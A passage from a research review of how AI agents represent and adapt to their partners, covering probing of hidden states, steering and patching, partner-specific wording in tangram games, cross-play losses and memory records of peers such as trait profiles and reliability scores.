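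At the start of an episode, no probe beat the baseline. Accuracy then rose for all three agents, but by different amounts. The paper plots these accuracies as curves without giving the numbers, so the ranking of the agents is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

| Agent | Partners in training | Could assign subtasks | Probe accuracy late in the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Many | Yes | Highest |
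| Single-partner | One | Yes | Middle |
| Non-influential | Many | No | Lowest, but above where it started |

Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that agents model their partners when there is pressure to do so, by which they mean that the agent can decide what its partner does. The comparison between the full and non-influential agents fits that reading, but the single-partner agent fits it less well. It trained with only one partner, so nothing rewarded it for telling partners apart, yet its hidden states indicated partners' speeds more accurately than those of an agent that had met the whole range. Some of this could be luck in training, because the experimenters kept only the best of five training runs for each kitchen.

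It could also be a passive trace of the scene. A fast partner fills the pot sooner, so an agent that only keeps track of the pot will pass through different states with fast and slow partners. The averaging would strengthen any such trace. For example, one number in the hidden state might be 1 if the partner has just moved and 0 if it hasn't, and be overwritten at the next step. This number would average 0.5 with a partner that moves every second step and 0.1 with one that moves every tenth. A probe that reads a single step could tell the two partners apart about 70 per cent of the time, while one that reads the average of a hundred steps would almost never be wrong, even though the agent never held that average. Probing the state at one late step would show how much the agent had accumulated.

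The non-influential agent may also have had less evidence about its partner. It could not choose which subtask its partner did, and the experimenters switched the partner from one to the other, apparently halfway through each run. Before the switch, the agent had not seen how fast the partner was at the second subtask, so its memory could not have contained that information. An agent with control could try the partner at both subtasks in the first minute. The lower accuracy might therefore reflect poorer evidence as much as weaker pressure to model the partner.

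The information that remained may not be excess modelling, because the agent may still have had a use for it. An agent that can't give orders still decides what to do itself, and with a slow server it may do better to carry the soup out. The blind agents had no subtask to assign either, but their partners' competence still affected how much work was left for them. Establishing excess would require working out the best policy with each partner when the agent has no control, then showing that the hidden state separates partners for whom that policy is the same. The published probes were not designed to do this. We would expect their accuracy to rise whether the hidden state held useful knowledge, a trace of the pot or real excess.

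### Comparing with an untrained network

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained a baseline probe to predict the true speeds from random numbers. This measures how well a probe scores when its input contains no information about those speeds, but not how much information any network would pick up from observing the same kitchen.

An untrained network can serve as a baseline for the probe. The experimenter keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones, feeds the network the observations recorded during the trained agent's episodes, and trains the same kind of probe on the resulting states. A random recurrent network still mixes each observation into its state and retains traces of recent ones, so a probe may score well above chance even though the network has learned nothing. The observations must be recorded from the trained agent because a network with random weights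 would cook no soup if it chose the actions, and its episodes would look nothing like the trained agent's.

The choice of control can make a large difference. Karvonen trained a probe to classify chess players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the trained model and 69.3 per cent on the same architecture with random weights. The model's training therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of the probe's accuracy, rather than the roughly 40 points by which it beat chance.

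If the non-influential agent in the kitchen scored no higher than its random twin, we could attribute the remainder to a passive trace. A higher score would mean that training had taught the agent to keep information that correlates with the partner's speed, although that information could still be the state of the pot. A lower score would mean that training had led the agent to discard information about its partner.

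Garg offers a second control, which also deals with the problem of unequal evidence. The experimenter estimates a floor, the best score possible from some restricted part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from all of it. The probe's score then becomes a share of the distance between them:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For an agent with a memory, a sensible floor is the score achievable from the current view of the kitchen alone, and the ceiling is the score achievable from everything the agent has seen so far. Suppose the full agent scores 0.80 with a floor of 0.70 and a ceiling of 0.90, while the non-influential agent scores 0.55 with a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.60. Each agent has retained half of what its memory could have added, even though the full agent's score is much higher.

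This kind of reversal occurred in one of Garg's experiments, in which small networks had to combine the results of several simulated studies. When the data changed, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share that the probe recovered rose from 78 to 82 per cent. The probe's score alone would have suggested that the networks' internal representation had got worse.

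### Information that an agent holds but does not use

A probe that passes all these controls shows only that the hidden state contains the information. The partner's speed could be encoded there without affecting the agent's actions, just as a line in a notes file has no effect if the agent never retrieves it. To test whether an agent uses the information, researchers change the activations and observe what the agent does.

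The simplest intervention is steering, which adds a vector to the internal state:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The vector $d$ is a direction that a probe or a comparison of averages has linked to some property, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Karvonen averaged the chess model's activations in games between strong players, subtracted the average from weak players' games, and called the result a skill vector. He then had the model play the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, on boards that began with 20 random moves. Adding skill vectors raised the larger model's win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, and subtracting them lowered it to 5.9 per cent, so what the probe had found was connected to how the model played.

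*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)* reports an informal experiment with a different outcome. Two agents on a grid were each assigned one of three corridors to reach, and neither knew the other's assignment. After five steps, a probe could recover the partner's corridor from an agent's hidden state with an F1 score of 0.903. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and guessing would score about a third. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state slightly changed the agent's next action but had no effect on its longer-run behaviour. This could mean that the agent ignored the information. According to the paper, it is more likely that the direction that best predicts the partner's goal differs from the one the agent's policy responds to. The two agents also shared one set of weights, so the probe's accuracy may come partly from this sharing rather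 than from the agent observing its partner.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, show that the effect of steering a model's activations depends heavily on how the direction is chosen. They studied language models' inferences about their users, such as education or income. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, steering along a difference of average activations changed 21 per cent of the model's answers about the user, compared with 13 per cent for a random direction. They then trained a 128-number summary of the activations. They injected it into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, and adjusted it until the copy gave the same answers about the user as the original. Steering through this summary changed 78 per cent of the answers. An experimenter who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the model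 barely used its inferences about the user.

But the better method was less precise than that figure suggests, since it also changed 37 per cent of the answers about attributes it was not aimed at. The effects also extended beyond quiz answers. When Holmov and colleagues changed what a model had inferred about the user's intentions, they changed whether it refused an identically worded request.

Patching doesn't require choosing a direction. The experimenter copies activations from one run into another, so the agent continues with a state that really occurred. In the kitchen, we could take two runs at moments when the scene looks the same, one with a partner that prepares quickly and one with a partner that serves quickly, and copy the hidden state from the first into the second. If the agent now tells the fast server to prepare ingredients, it is acting on what the first run left in its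 memory. Copying any state may also disrupt what the agent remembers about the pot, so for comparison we would need to copy in a state from another run with a fast server.

Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a related test, in which an agent starts an episode with its hidden state from the end of an earlier episode with the same partner. If it adapts faster than an agent that starts with a fresh hidden state, the old state contains something useful about that partner. Carrying the state over would also make their agents more like persistent ones.

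An agent may also make only partial use of what it represents about its partner. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, probed three language models as they played simple games over many rounds. The probes usually recovered hidden facts about a game, such as the opponent's strategy, more accurately than the models stated them when asked. Yet steering these internal estimates only weakly affected the models' moves, and in about 95 per cent of games the models would have earned more by acting optimally on the estimates the probes recovered.

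### Probing for identity among equivalent partners

None of the probes so far measures excess modelling, because an agent may need to know its partner's speed, skill and strategy. A direct test has to hold the task-relevant class fixed, which a conditional probe does. In the kitchen with four partners, W and X should both prepare ingredients, so the experimenter would take only the sessions with those two and train a probe to identify which of them was present. The experimenter would do the same for Y and Z, who should both serve.

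If W and X are equally frequent, guessing is right half the time, and any score above that puts a lower limit on the excess. For a probe with error rate $e$ on new sessions,

$$I(M;P \mid T) \ge 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

If a linear probe is right 90 per cent of the time, for example, the state holds at least 0.53 excess bits. It could hold more, since a linear probe may miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. For the same reason, 50 per cent accuracy would not prove that the excess is zero.

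The result is easily confounded. If W happened to work mostly on onion soup, the probe could identify W from the recipe alone, so each partner has to appear equally often in every kitchen and with every recipe. Partners' names also have to be removed. It would also help to include two copies of one partner under different labels. The agent cannot tell the copies apart, so a probe that separates them must be picking up a flaw in the experiment.

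Some of this could be done with the existing Overcooked agents. An experimenter could group the 46 partners by the agent's best policy with each, then test whether the hidden state varies with partner speed within a group. That would show whether the hidden state records speed more finely than the task requires. It would not show whether it records individuals, because all the partners run on the same two networks, and two partners with the same pair of speeds are identical. To test for individuals, the experimenter would have to add a harmless habit, such as always putting bowls on the left counter, and check that it doesn't change the best policy.

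### Language models: types of user and types of opponent

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) comes closest to a conditional probe on a language model. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 30-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores higher in that round, but both players score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The model faced five kinds of opponent: one always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one copied the model's previous move, and one, called GRIM, cooperated until the model first defected and then always defected.

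The best reply to each of the first three opponents is to defect every time. A player that already knows this can treat them as one class under the definition of a task-necessary model. Das and Dube interrupted the model after each sentence of its reasoning, asked it in a multiple-choice question which kind of opponent it faced, and recorded the probability of each answer. These probabilities settled after a median of 29 per cent of the reasoning against the opponent that always defected, and 40 per cent against the one that always cooperated. The model identified the random opponent only 26 per cent of the time, but its average probability of choosing the best action was still 0.87.

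So the model separated two opponents that call for the same reply. This does not count as excess, because the model did not know the best reply at the start, and to find it, it had to rule out an opponent that would retaliate. The prompt also listed the last ten rounds, which made the difference between constant cooperation and constant defection obvious. The question may also have led the model to draw a distinction it would otherwise have ignored.

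The design provides a useful check because, ten rounds after the model triggers GRIM's permanent defection, the visible history can be identical to one against the opponent that always defects. If a probe could still distinguish the two opponents, it would have to be using information other than the opponent's behaviour.

Sobotka and colleagues took more care to show that their probes found something the model had inferred. They trained a second probe of the same kind directly on the information in the prompt. It predicted the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves, nearly as well as the internal probe did, but stayed near chance on the opponent's type, which takes more inference. However, the opponent in these games is always called "Player 1", and each game has a new opponent. In another of their games, the probe identifies which player is secretly the impostor,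 but a player holds that role for only one game.

Research on how models represent users has the same limit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces the neurons behind a model's guesses about a user's gender, religion or country, such as a guess based on a remark about lifting weights. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains a network to report such attributes from another model's activations. The summary that Holmov and colleagues trained covers 13 attributes. Answers about these attributes would not distinguish two users who matched on all 13.

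Some of these probes may only be picking up words, even when used as tests for types. Garg re-examined a set of probes from 2024 that predicted a user's age, gender, education and social status from a model's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A simple classifier given only the text of the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attributes, so they can't show whether the model had inferred anything about the user. Holmov and colleagues found a related problem when they trained probes on prompts that stated the user's attributes outright. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on other such prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations.

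Both problems would be worse with individual peers, whose messages usually carry a name and a recognisable style. On the help desk, peers C and E make different mistakes that call for the same check, so they are equivalent for the task. A conditional probe would try to tell from the agent's activations whether C or E wrote a draft that carries no name. A classifier given only the words of the drafts would provide the baseline. The experimenter would run the test with and without the agent's notes on its peers in the prompt. If the probe beat the baseline only when the notes were present, the excess information about C and E would have come from the notes rather than from anything the model had picked up in the session.

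## Do language-model agents adapt to one partner or to partners in general?

An agent can hold information that distinguishes peer C from peer E and still treat the two alike, so we have to compare how it behaves with each. Psychologists have long done this with people by recording what pairs of speakers call things.

In one classic task, two people repeatedly describe abstract shapes to each other. One might begin with "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and a few rounds later say only "the dinosaur". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs documented this shortening in 1986. In 1996, Brennan and Clark called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular people about how to refer to something.

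A speaker can use a short name without having a pact. *When conceptual pacts are broken* contrasts pacts with mere precedent, in which a speaker has come to associate the shape with the words. A speaker who has said "the dinosaur" five times might say it to anyone the sixth time. Changing the partner should reveal the difference, because a speaker with a pact has a reason to give a newcomer the long description and to go back to "the dinosaur" when the old partner returns.

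The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a related distinction between personal common ground, which comes from experiences with specific people, and communal common ground, which members of a culture share with huge numbers of strangers. Two agents that run on the same model have an extreme form of communal common ground before they interact.

### Does a pact need a model of the partner?

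Clark and Marshall argued in 1978 that people keep a "reference diary", a log of events they have experienced with others. To decide whether a friend will understand "the man in the red shirt", a speaker searches the diary for an occasion when the speaker, the friend and the man were all present, in person or in conversation.

Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production*, doubt that anyone could keep such a diary. Events have no clear edges, so it is unclear what would count as one entry. In a conversation among five people, each would have to note who had attended to every remark. They propose that speakers rely on ordinary memory instead. The partner acts as a cue, so whatever the speaker strongly associates with that partner comes to mind more easily. In one of their telephone transcripts, a woman complains that she can't study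 when she is with Patrick. She has not mentioned him earlier in the call, but her friend knows who he is. On this account, she mentioned him without checking what her friend knew, because talking to this friend had already made him easy to think of.

Horton and Gerrig looked at 40 ten-minute transcripts and found the kind of mistakes that this account predicts. One speaker says that she has told her friend about some shampoo, then immediately asks whether she has. An association between the friend and that sort of news would produce this confusion, but an accurate record of what she had told her friend would prevent it. Horton and Gerrig acknowledge that transcripts can't show what a speaker was thinking, and that people sometimes do stop to work out what a partner knows. *Partner-specific adaptation in dialogue* (2009) differs on the early stages of processing. It finds no good evidence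 that these stages have to ignore the partner's perspective, and concludes that people can adapt to it quite early in some circumstances, such as when they have already formed a view of what the partner knows or needs.

The dispute matters for artificial agents because many of them have a memory like the one Horton and Gerrig describe. If an agent's software retrieves notes by the sender's name, a message from D retrieves the note that D calls a certain shape "the dinosaur". The agent can then use that term without storing anything about D's beliefs or aims. So partner-specific wording would show that the agent has linked some information to D, but not that it models D's mind.

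### Comparing real pairs with pairs that never met

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents form pacts at all. Their human data came from an existing collection of 42 pairs who played 3,288 rounds of a tangram game. Both players see a board of 20 pieces. One player, the informant, also sees which piece is the target and describes it so the other can pick it out. A correct guess earns a point, and the players swap roles. A wrong guess loses two points, and the round continues.

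Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents (the August 2025 version) play 905 rounds. The agents couldn't click on a piece, so each piece had a two-letter tag, which the players were not to mention until the software asked for it. The model kept the whole conversation and all the images from earlier rounds, so it had the information it needed to form a pact. They had also tried two other models, but Llama-3.2-Vision could rarely read the tags, and GPT-4o often mentioned them too early.

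Humans succeeded in 99.79 per cent of rounds and agents in 95.03 per cent. Agents failed more often later in a session, which Wang and colleagues link to the greater need for shared history at that stage. The rule for ending a session offers a simpler explanation. The software stopped a session at the first leaked tag, which happened in all 45 sessions, and there were 45 failed rounds. If the failed rounds are the ones with leaked tags, each session's only failure had to come in its last round, whatever the agents had learned about each other.

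Humans took about five turns to complete a successful round at the start of the session and about two by the middle. Agents averaged 2.03 turns, with little change throughout. This lack of change is weaker evidence than it looks, because two turns was close to the minimum for an agent pair, since the informant had to describe the piece and the guesser had to announce that it knew the answer.

Word count is more informative, since the agents' descriptions were long enough to shorten considerably. Between the first and second time a piece was the target, human informants cut their descriptions from 29.0 words to 15.3, or by 47 per cent. Agent informants cut theirs from 71.7 to 69.1, or by less than 4 per cent. An agent would describe the piece that people called "the batman" as a lime-green three-pronged crown on a wide, low rectangle with a notch.

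Agents did often repeat each other's words, which could look like a pact. To test whether they would have used the same words with any partner, Wang and colleagues built pseudo-dyads, artificial pairs assembled from the records of two real pairs. Suppose pair A described the crown-shaped piece in its seventh round and pair B described it in its eighth. The procedure matches these two rounds, so the piece is the same and the stage of the game is similar, but the two speakers never played together.

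Matched rounds must always have the same target (the same outline for humans, the same exact piece for agents), and their round numbers can differ by at most two. The procedure also looks for rounds with similar numbers of turns and the same outcome, but relaxes these conditions if it finds no match. It starts with the pairs that played longest and uses each pair only once. This produced 20 artificial agent pairs with 238 rounds, and 21 artificial human pairs with 204 rounds.

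Wang and colleagues then counted the turns that contained at least one expression both speakers used, or a close variant of one. They compared real and artificial pairs using an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 means that shared history makes no difference.

| | Odds ratio, real against artificial pairs | 95% interval |
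|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6.85 | 6.51 to 7.20 |
| Agents | 1.26 | 0.99 to 1.61 |

About one turn in five contained a shared expression in real human pairs. An odds ratio of 6.85 would imply roughly one turn in 28 for artificial pairs, which had no shared history. Some of this gap may arise because real pairs averaged 78 rounds and artificial ones about 10, which left less opportunity for repetition. But the share in real pairs also rose from about 10 per cent of turns in the first few rounds to 30 per cent or more by round 30, as we would expect if pacts were accumulating.

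For agents, the average overlap was 97.9 per cent in real pairs and 98.2 per cent in artificial ones, so two copies of GPT-5 that had never played together used each other's words about as often as two that had. This is good evidence that the overlap comes from what the copies have in common, their training and their long descriptions, so overlap alone should not count as a sign of a relationship.

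This result is much weaker evidence that agents have no partner-specific wording at all. Agent turns averaged about 59 tokens, so nearly every turn was bound to contain some shared expression, and the measure had almost no room to rise. If the rate is 98 per cent without shared history, an odds ratio of 1.26 raises it only to 98.4 per cent, and even 1.61, the top of the interval, only to 98.7. A second measure, the number of shared expressions a pair uses in each round, has more room to rise. Real agent pairs scored modestly higher on it in the middle rounds, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that interaction history made a marginal contribution.

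The agents also had little reason to form a pact, because the game didn't penalize long descriptions and a 70-word description works with any partner who can see the board. The task therefore required almost no model of the partner. Wang and colleagues deliberately left out a length penalty to match the instructions given to the humans, but people find long descriptions tiring and agents presumably don't. They cite work by Vaduguru and colleagues (2026) in which models developed short conventions after training that rewarded both success and brevity. We therefore can't tell from the lack of pacts in this game what agents would do if long descriptions were penalized.

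The agent results also all come from one model. Every agent pair saw the same sequence of 80 boards from a single human session, though starting at different points. The agents' sessions were short, so each piece was the target only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for humans. Wang and colleagues call their method a diagnostic check and not a causal test. The speakers in an artificial pair never interact, so the comparison can't show what would happen if someone replaced an agent's partner in the middle of a game.

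### Replacing the partner and measuring the loss

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning can make that replacement directly. They train several pairs separately, then pair each agent with partners from the other training runs and record the scores in a table called a cross-play matrix. The invented example below uses three pairs, and higher scores are better.

| | Second player from pair 1 | From pair 2 | From pair 3 |
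|---|---|---|---|
| **First player from pair 1** | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| **From pair 2** | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| **From pair 3** | 12 | 10 | 22 |

The diagonal holds the scores with original partners. Their mean, $D$, is (20 + 18 + 22) / 3 = 20. The other six scores are with strangers, and their mean, $O$, is 60 / 6 = 10. The proportional loss is

$$\frac{D - O}{D} = \frac{20 - 10}{20} = 0.5$$

so the agents lose half their score when they change partners. The ratio makes sense only if zero on the scale means that the team achieved nothing. If the game gave every team a bonus of 100 points, $D$ would be 120 and $O$ would be 110, and the loss would fall to 0.08 although the agents behaved exactly as before. In the tangram game, where a wrong guess costs two points and totals can be negative, it would be safer to report $D$ and $O$ themselves.

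A large loss shows that performance depends on the partner, but not that either agent has a model of the partner. Suppose two robots must pass each other in a corridor, and they score 10 if they pass and 0 if they collide. One training run produces a pair that always keeps left, and another a pair that always keeps right. Each robot scores 10 with its own partner and 0 with a robot from the other pair, so the loss is 1, the largest possible without negative scores. The loss comes from the fixed rule that each pair learned together, which the robots can follow without any memory.

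Adding more pairs can show this. With two pairs that keep left and two that keep right, a robot scores 10 with one of the three available strangers and 0 with the other two. $O$ is now 3.3 and the loss is 0.67, but there is no loss when the stranger keeps to the same side as the robot. The matrix has two types of partner, and no robot does better with its own partner than with another of the same type.

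The opposite mistake is also possible, which is to take a small loss as evidence that an agent doesn't model its partners. An agent that quickly models each new partner might do nearly as well with strangers as with its old partner, so its loss would be close to zero. An agent that ignored its partners would also have a loss close to zero if it worked in a way that anyone could fit in with. The GPT-5 pairs might well show little loss if someone swapped their guessers, because their descriptions seem to suit any reader.

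If an agent's memories can be removed, an experimenter can run a more precise test by keeping the partner and erasing only what the agent has stored about it. Suppose a pair scores 20 together and 10 with strangers, but still scores 19 after the erasure. The agent's stored model of its partner then accounts for at most about one point of the ten-point difference. The rest would come from how well the two agents' habits fit together, or from what the partner remembers about the agent. Chu and colleagues used a variant of this test with PeerMem, in which they shuffled records among peers.

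### Reacting to a partner and anticipating it

Two agents may coordinate well because each responds to what it sees the other doing, which requires much less than predicting what the other will do next. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) separated responding from predicting in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, using a simulated house where a robot and a simulated human did chores such as moving plates to the kitchen. The same language model controlled both, through separate planners that could not send each other messages. Only the simulated human could clean or fill things or switch appliances on and off.

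Szlatincsán and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three kinds of help with four language models, on 1,000 tasks each. The first let an agent see what its partner was doing, for example "Walking in hallway_1", whenever they were in the same room. The second automatically pooled what agents in the same room knew about where objects were. The third required each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

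Seeing the partner reduced wasted work for every model. For DeepSeek V3.2, the measure of unnecessary rearrangement fell from 38.2 to 28.1 per cent. Pooling object knowledge mainly saved time, shortening tasks by about a quarter for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek. Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. In these results for DeepSeek, the last column shows how often the robot named the right type of action when it had to predict.

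| Help available | Success without prediction | Success with prediction | Right type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 75.2% | 27.9% |
| Object knowledge | 82.2% | 75.6% | 37.1% |
| Partner's visible state | 83.6% | 78.4% | 43.8% |
| Both | 82.4% | 80.0% | 49.0% |

For DeepSeek's agents, predicting a partner's actions hurt performance less as the predictions became more accurate, which suggests that the agents acted on them. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch the cup, for example, may leave the cup where it is. The pattern was weaker for Gemini and absent for the two Llama models.

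Even the accuracy figures are generous, because they count a prediction as correct if it matches either the partner's current action or its next one. Agents planned at different moments, so the partner was usually in the middle of an action when an agent made its prediction. If the partner is walking to a table with a cup, "it will walk to the table" counts as correct, although the next action is putting the cup down. When Szlatincsán and colleagues accepted only the next action, accuracy on the type of action fell by 36.5 per cent on average. The best result in the ordinary setting was 35.4 per cent for the robot and 33.3 per cent for the simulated human, both with the larger Llama model.

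In a further test, that Llama model had full knowledge of every object in the house. Letting the agents see each other's state raised accuracy under the generous rule by 8.6 points for the robot and 6.6 for the simulated human. Under the strict rule, accuracy fell by 0.3 points for the robot and 2.8 for the simulated human. So seeing the partner's state helped an agent recognise what the partner was already doing, but didn't help it predict what the partner would do next.

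The set-up may partly explain why prediction hurt performance. The prediction and the agent's own reasoning had to fit within a limit of 250 tokens per planning step, and the instruction to predict came with extra text about the partner's abilities. Each combination was run only once, so differences of a point or two mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain why performance fell in 15 of 16 cases.

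None of this requires a model of an individual. An agent that sees its partner carrying the plates can leave them alone, whoever the partner is. Prediction could be just as general. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that some agents predicted their partner's actions by asking what they would do themselves, which is reasonable when both run on the same model. A test for knowledge of an individual would need partners that differ in some lasting way. For example, one might always clear the kitchen first and another the bedroom. An agent that had learned these habits by working with both should predict different actions from each partner before either has done anything.

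### Meeting a partner halfway

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied partners with lasting differences in their appetite for risk. Players choose one of nine locations. Location $L$ is worth $L^2$ points, but a predator is more likely to attack at higher numbers, and an attack deducts 10 points. Players first learn the risks in 120 rounds alone, then play 60 rounds with one partner. In each of these rounds, both players predict the other's choice, choose a location, and end up at the midpoint of the two choices.

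Okada and colleagues ran 800 agents on Llama-3.3-70B, in 400 pairs, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. Short statements at the start of the prompt made some agents risk-averse, some neutral and some bold. Partners moved towards each other in both human and agent pairs. In human pairs, the more cautious partner moved by 0.34 locations on average and the bolder one by 0.54. In agent pairs, the more cautious partner moved more, by 0.67 locations compared with 0.36 for the bolder one.

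Some of this movement would happen without any social influence, because Okada and colleagues labelled the members of a pair by their choices in the last 60 solo rounds. A player who was unusually cautious in those rounds by chance would tend to look bolder later.

The round-by-round results are more revealing. Okada and colleagues estimated how a player's next move depends on its distance from the partner and on the partner's last step. Without the terms for attacks and individual differences, the model is

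$$\Delta x_i = \beta_d\,(x_i - x_j) + \beta_p\,\Delta x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two players' locations and $\Delta$ marks a change. For humans, $\beta_d$ was −0.371 and $\beta_p$ was −0.147. For agents, they were −0.076 and −0.016, and the second is too small to tell apart from zero. Imagine a player two locations ahead of a partner who has just stepped one location closer. These terms would move a human back by 0.89 of a location and an agent by 0.17. People answered a concession with a concession, and there was little sign that agents did.

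Okada and colleagues also fitted a weight $w$ for how much each player's choice reflected its partner's expected choice. A weight of 0 means the player ignored the partner, 1 means it went wherever it expected the partner to go, and a negative value means it moved the other way. The average was 0.34 for humans and 0.21 for agents, and 42 per cent of agents had weights of zero or below, compared with 22 per cent of humans. The agents' average varied widely by type of pair. It was 0.39 for a risk-averse agent and a neutral one, 0.00 for a bold agent and a neutral one, and 0.31 for two bold agents. But two bold agents wanted nearly the same location, so their choices are probably weak evidence of whether either was accommodating the other.

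Every prompt contained the full record of earlier rounds, including all the partner's choices, so a lack of information can't explain the weak response. But the agents answered with a single number and had no space to reason first. All of them ran on the same model, and the statements about risk may have made them more rigid than people are.

Agents' statements about their partners were also a poor guide to how they treated them. After each round, players divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. Humans with a higher $w$ tended to do this less self-servingly, even after Okada and colleagues adjusted for the distance between partners. The link was weaker for agents and no longer detectable after the same adjustment.

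Each agent had only one partner, so the experiment can't distinguish adapting to that particular partner from a general tendency to move towards any partner. An agent could do the latter by reading the last row of its record. It would help to replace the partner after 30 rounds, giving one group a newcomer with a different attitude to risk and another group a newcomer with the same attitude as the old partner. If agents adjusted only to newcomers with a different attitude, they would have been tracking their partner's boldness rather than the individual partner.

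## What changes when an agent keeps a memory of its peers between tasks?

In most of the experiments so far, agents lost what they had learned about a partner when the session ended. A persistent agent can write some of it down. On the help desk, an agent that asked D about billing this week could begin next week with a record of how D's answers turned out. The form of that record affects what the agent can do with it and what an experimenter can learn by altering it.

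### Notes, profiles and scores

The simplest record is a free-text note, such as "D caught a duplicate refund but missed the date", which the agent's software retrieves for a later task. Notes can hold details that no designer foresaw. But two notes about D may contradict each other, and the language model must weigh them again each time.

In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps a trait profile of each partner. It rates the partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and supports each rating with a few sentences of evidence. Four traits, including reliability and efficiency, describe competence, and the other four, including collaboration and trustworthiness, describe warmth. The agent revises the profile after each interaction, and its software adds the latest version to the prompt for the next decision. "Warmth" here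 refers to the partner's behavior, so a high rating means that the partner cooperates, not that the agent likes it.

Abdurahman and colleagues first tried this with Qwen3-8B in two simple games against scripted opponents. Each opponent had a fixed probability of choosing to cooperate and another of carrying out its chosen move successfully. In Stag Hunt, a player can hunt a stag, which takes both players to catch, or a hare, which pays less but takes only one. Agents without profiles ended up 65 per cent away from the payoff of the best strategy, compared with 15 per cent for agents with profiles. Both groups could read the full history of play, so the profile only restated existing information in a form that the model could use.

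In a follow-up, an agent played 25 rounds and then took only its finished profile into a new game. It did about as well as an agent that kept updating its profile, and better in the early rounds. But the new opponent was another script with the same two probabilities, and the profile would have suited any opponent of that type. The result is therefore evidence of memory for a type of partner rather than an individual.

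How much profiles help also depends on which model writes them. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify hidden enemies, agents running on GPT-4o-mini scored 25.3 without profiles, 29.5 with profiles by GPT-4o-mini and 36.5 with profiles by Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini tended to rate everyone favourably, and an agent has little reason to treat peers differently if their profiles are much the same.

Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, replaced the words with numbers. Their system describes each task by a list of numbers $\phi$, which stands for the kind of competence the task calls for, and keeps a matrix $M_p$ for each peer $p$. After the task, it learns whether each peer was right ($c_p = 1$) or wrong ($c_p = -1$), and updates every peer's matrix:

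$$M_p \leftarrow \gamma M_p + \eta\, c_p\, \phi\phi^\top$$

The factor $\gamma < 1$ shrinks the old evidence, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the new. When another task arrives, the peer's reliability score is $\phi^\top M_p\, \phi$. If there is only one kind of task, the record is a single number. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, three correct answers raise it from 0 to 2.71, and a mistake then lowers it to 1.44. If there are several kinds of task, D's successes on refunds add little to its score for billing unless the system describes the two in similar terms.

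Software can use these scores without using a language model to judge the peers' answers. On six benchmarks outside the system's training domains, sending each question to the highest-scoring peer got about 60.7 per cent of answers right. Always using the best single peer got 57.5 per cent right, and choosing the best peer for each subtest with hindsight got 60.8 per cent. Feng and colleagues can also convert the record into a vector and add it to a central model's activations while that model judges a peer's answer. A record stored outside the model can therefore affect it without being passed to it as text.

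| Record | Example of an entry about D | How it affects a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text notes | "Missed the date on two refunds" | The language model reads the notes that the software retrieves |
| Trait profile | Reliability 3 out of 7, with evidence | The language model reads the latest profile |
| Reliability score | 1.44 for billing questions | Software compares the numbers or adds them to activations |

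### Balancing reward against uncertainty

An agent that learns only from the peers it consults also can't discover that a peer is useful without trying it. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found that language models handle this problem badly. They had a model pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either peer A, which was right 60 per cent of the time, or peer B, which was right 50 per cent of the time. Each prompt listed how often the model had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right, and included a note that a peer with few attempts might deserve more.

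Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one, and send it nearly everything. They also did this when the two peers were equally good. The peer a model settled on could differ from run to run, so a single run can't show whether the model consistently favours one of them.

Choi and colleagues therefore took the choice away from the language model. Their system, MACE, selects peers by the LinUCB rule, which PeerMem later adopted. The rule is easier to follow if we replace its nine features with a single constant. Agent $i$'s record of peer $j$ then consists of the number of consultations, $n$, and the total reward that followed them, $b$. With the settings that PeerMem uses, the score is

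$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{b}{1+n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n}}$$

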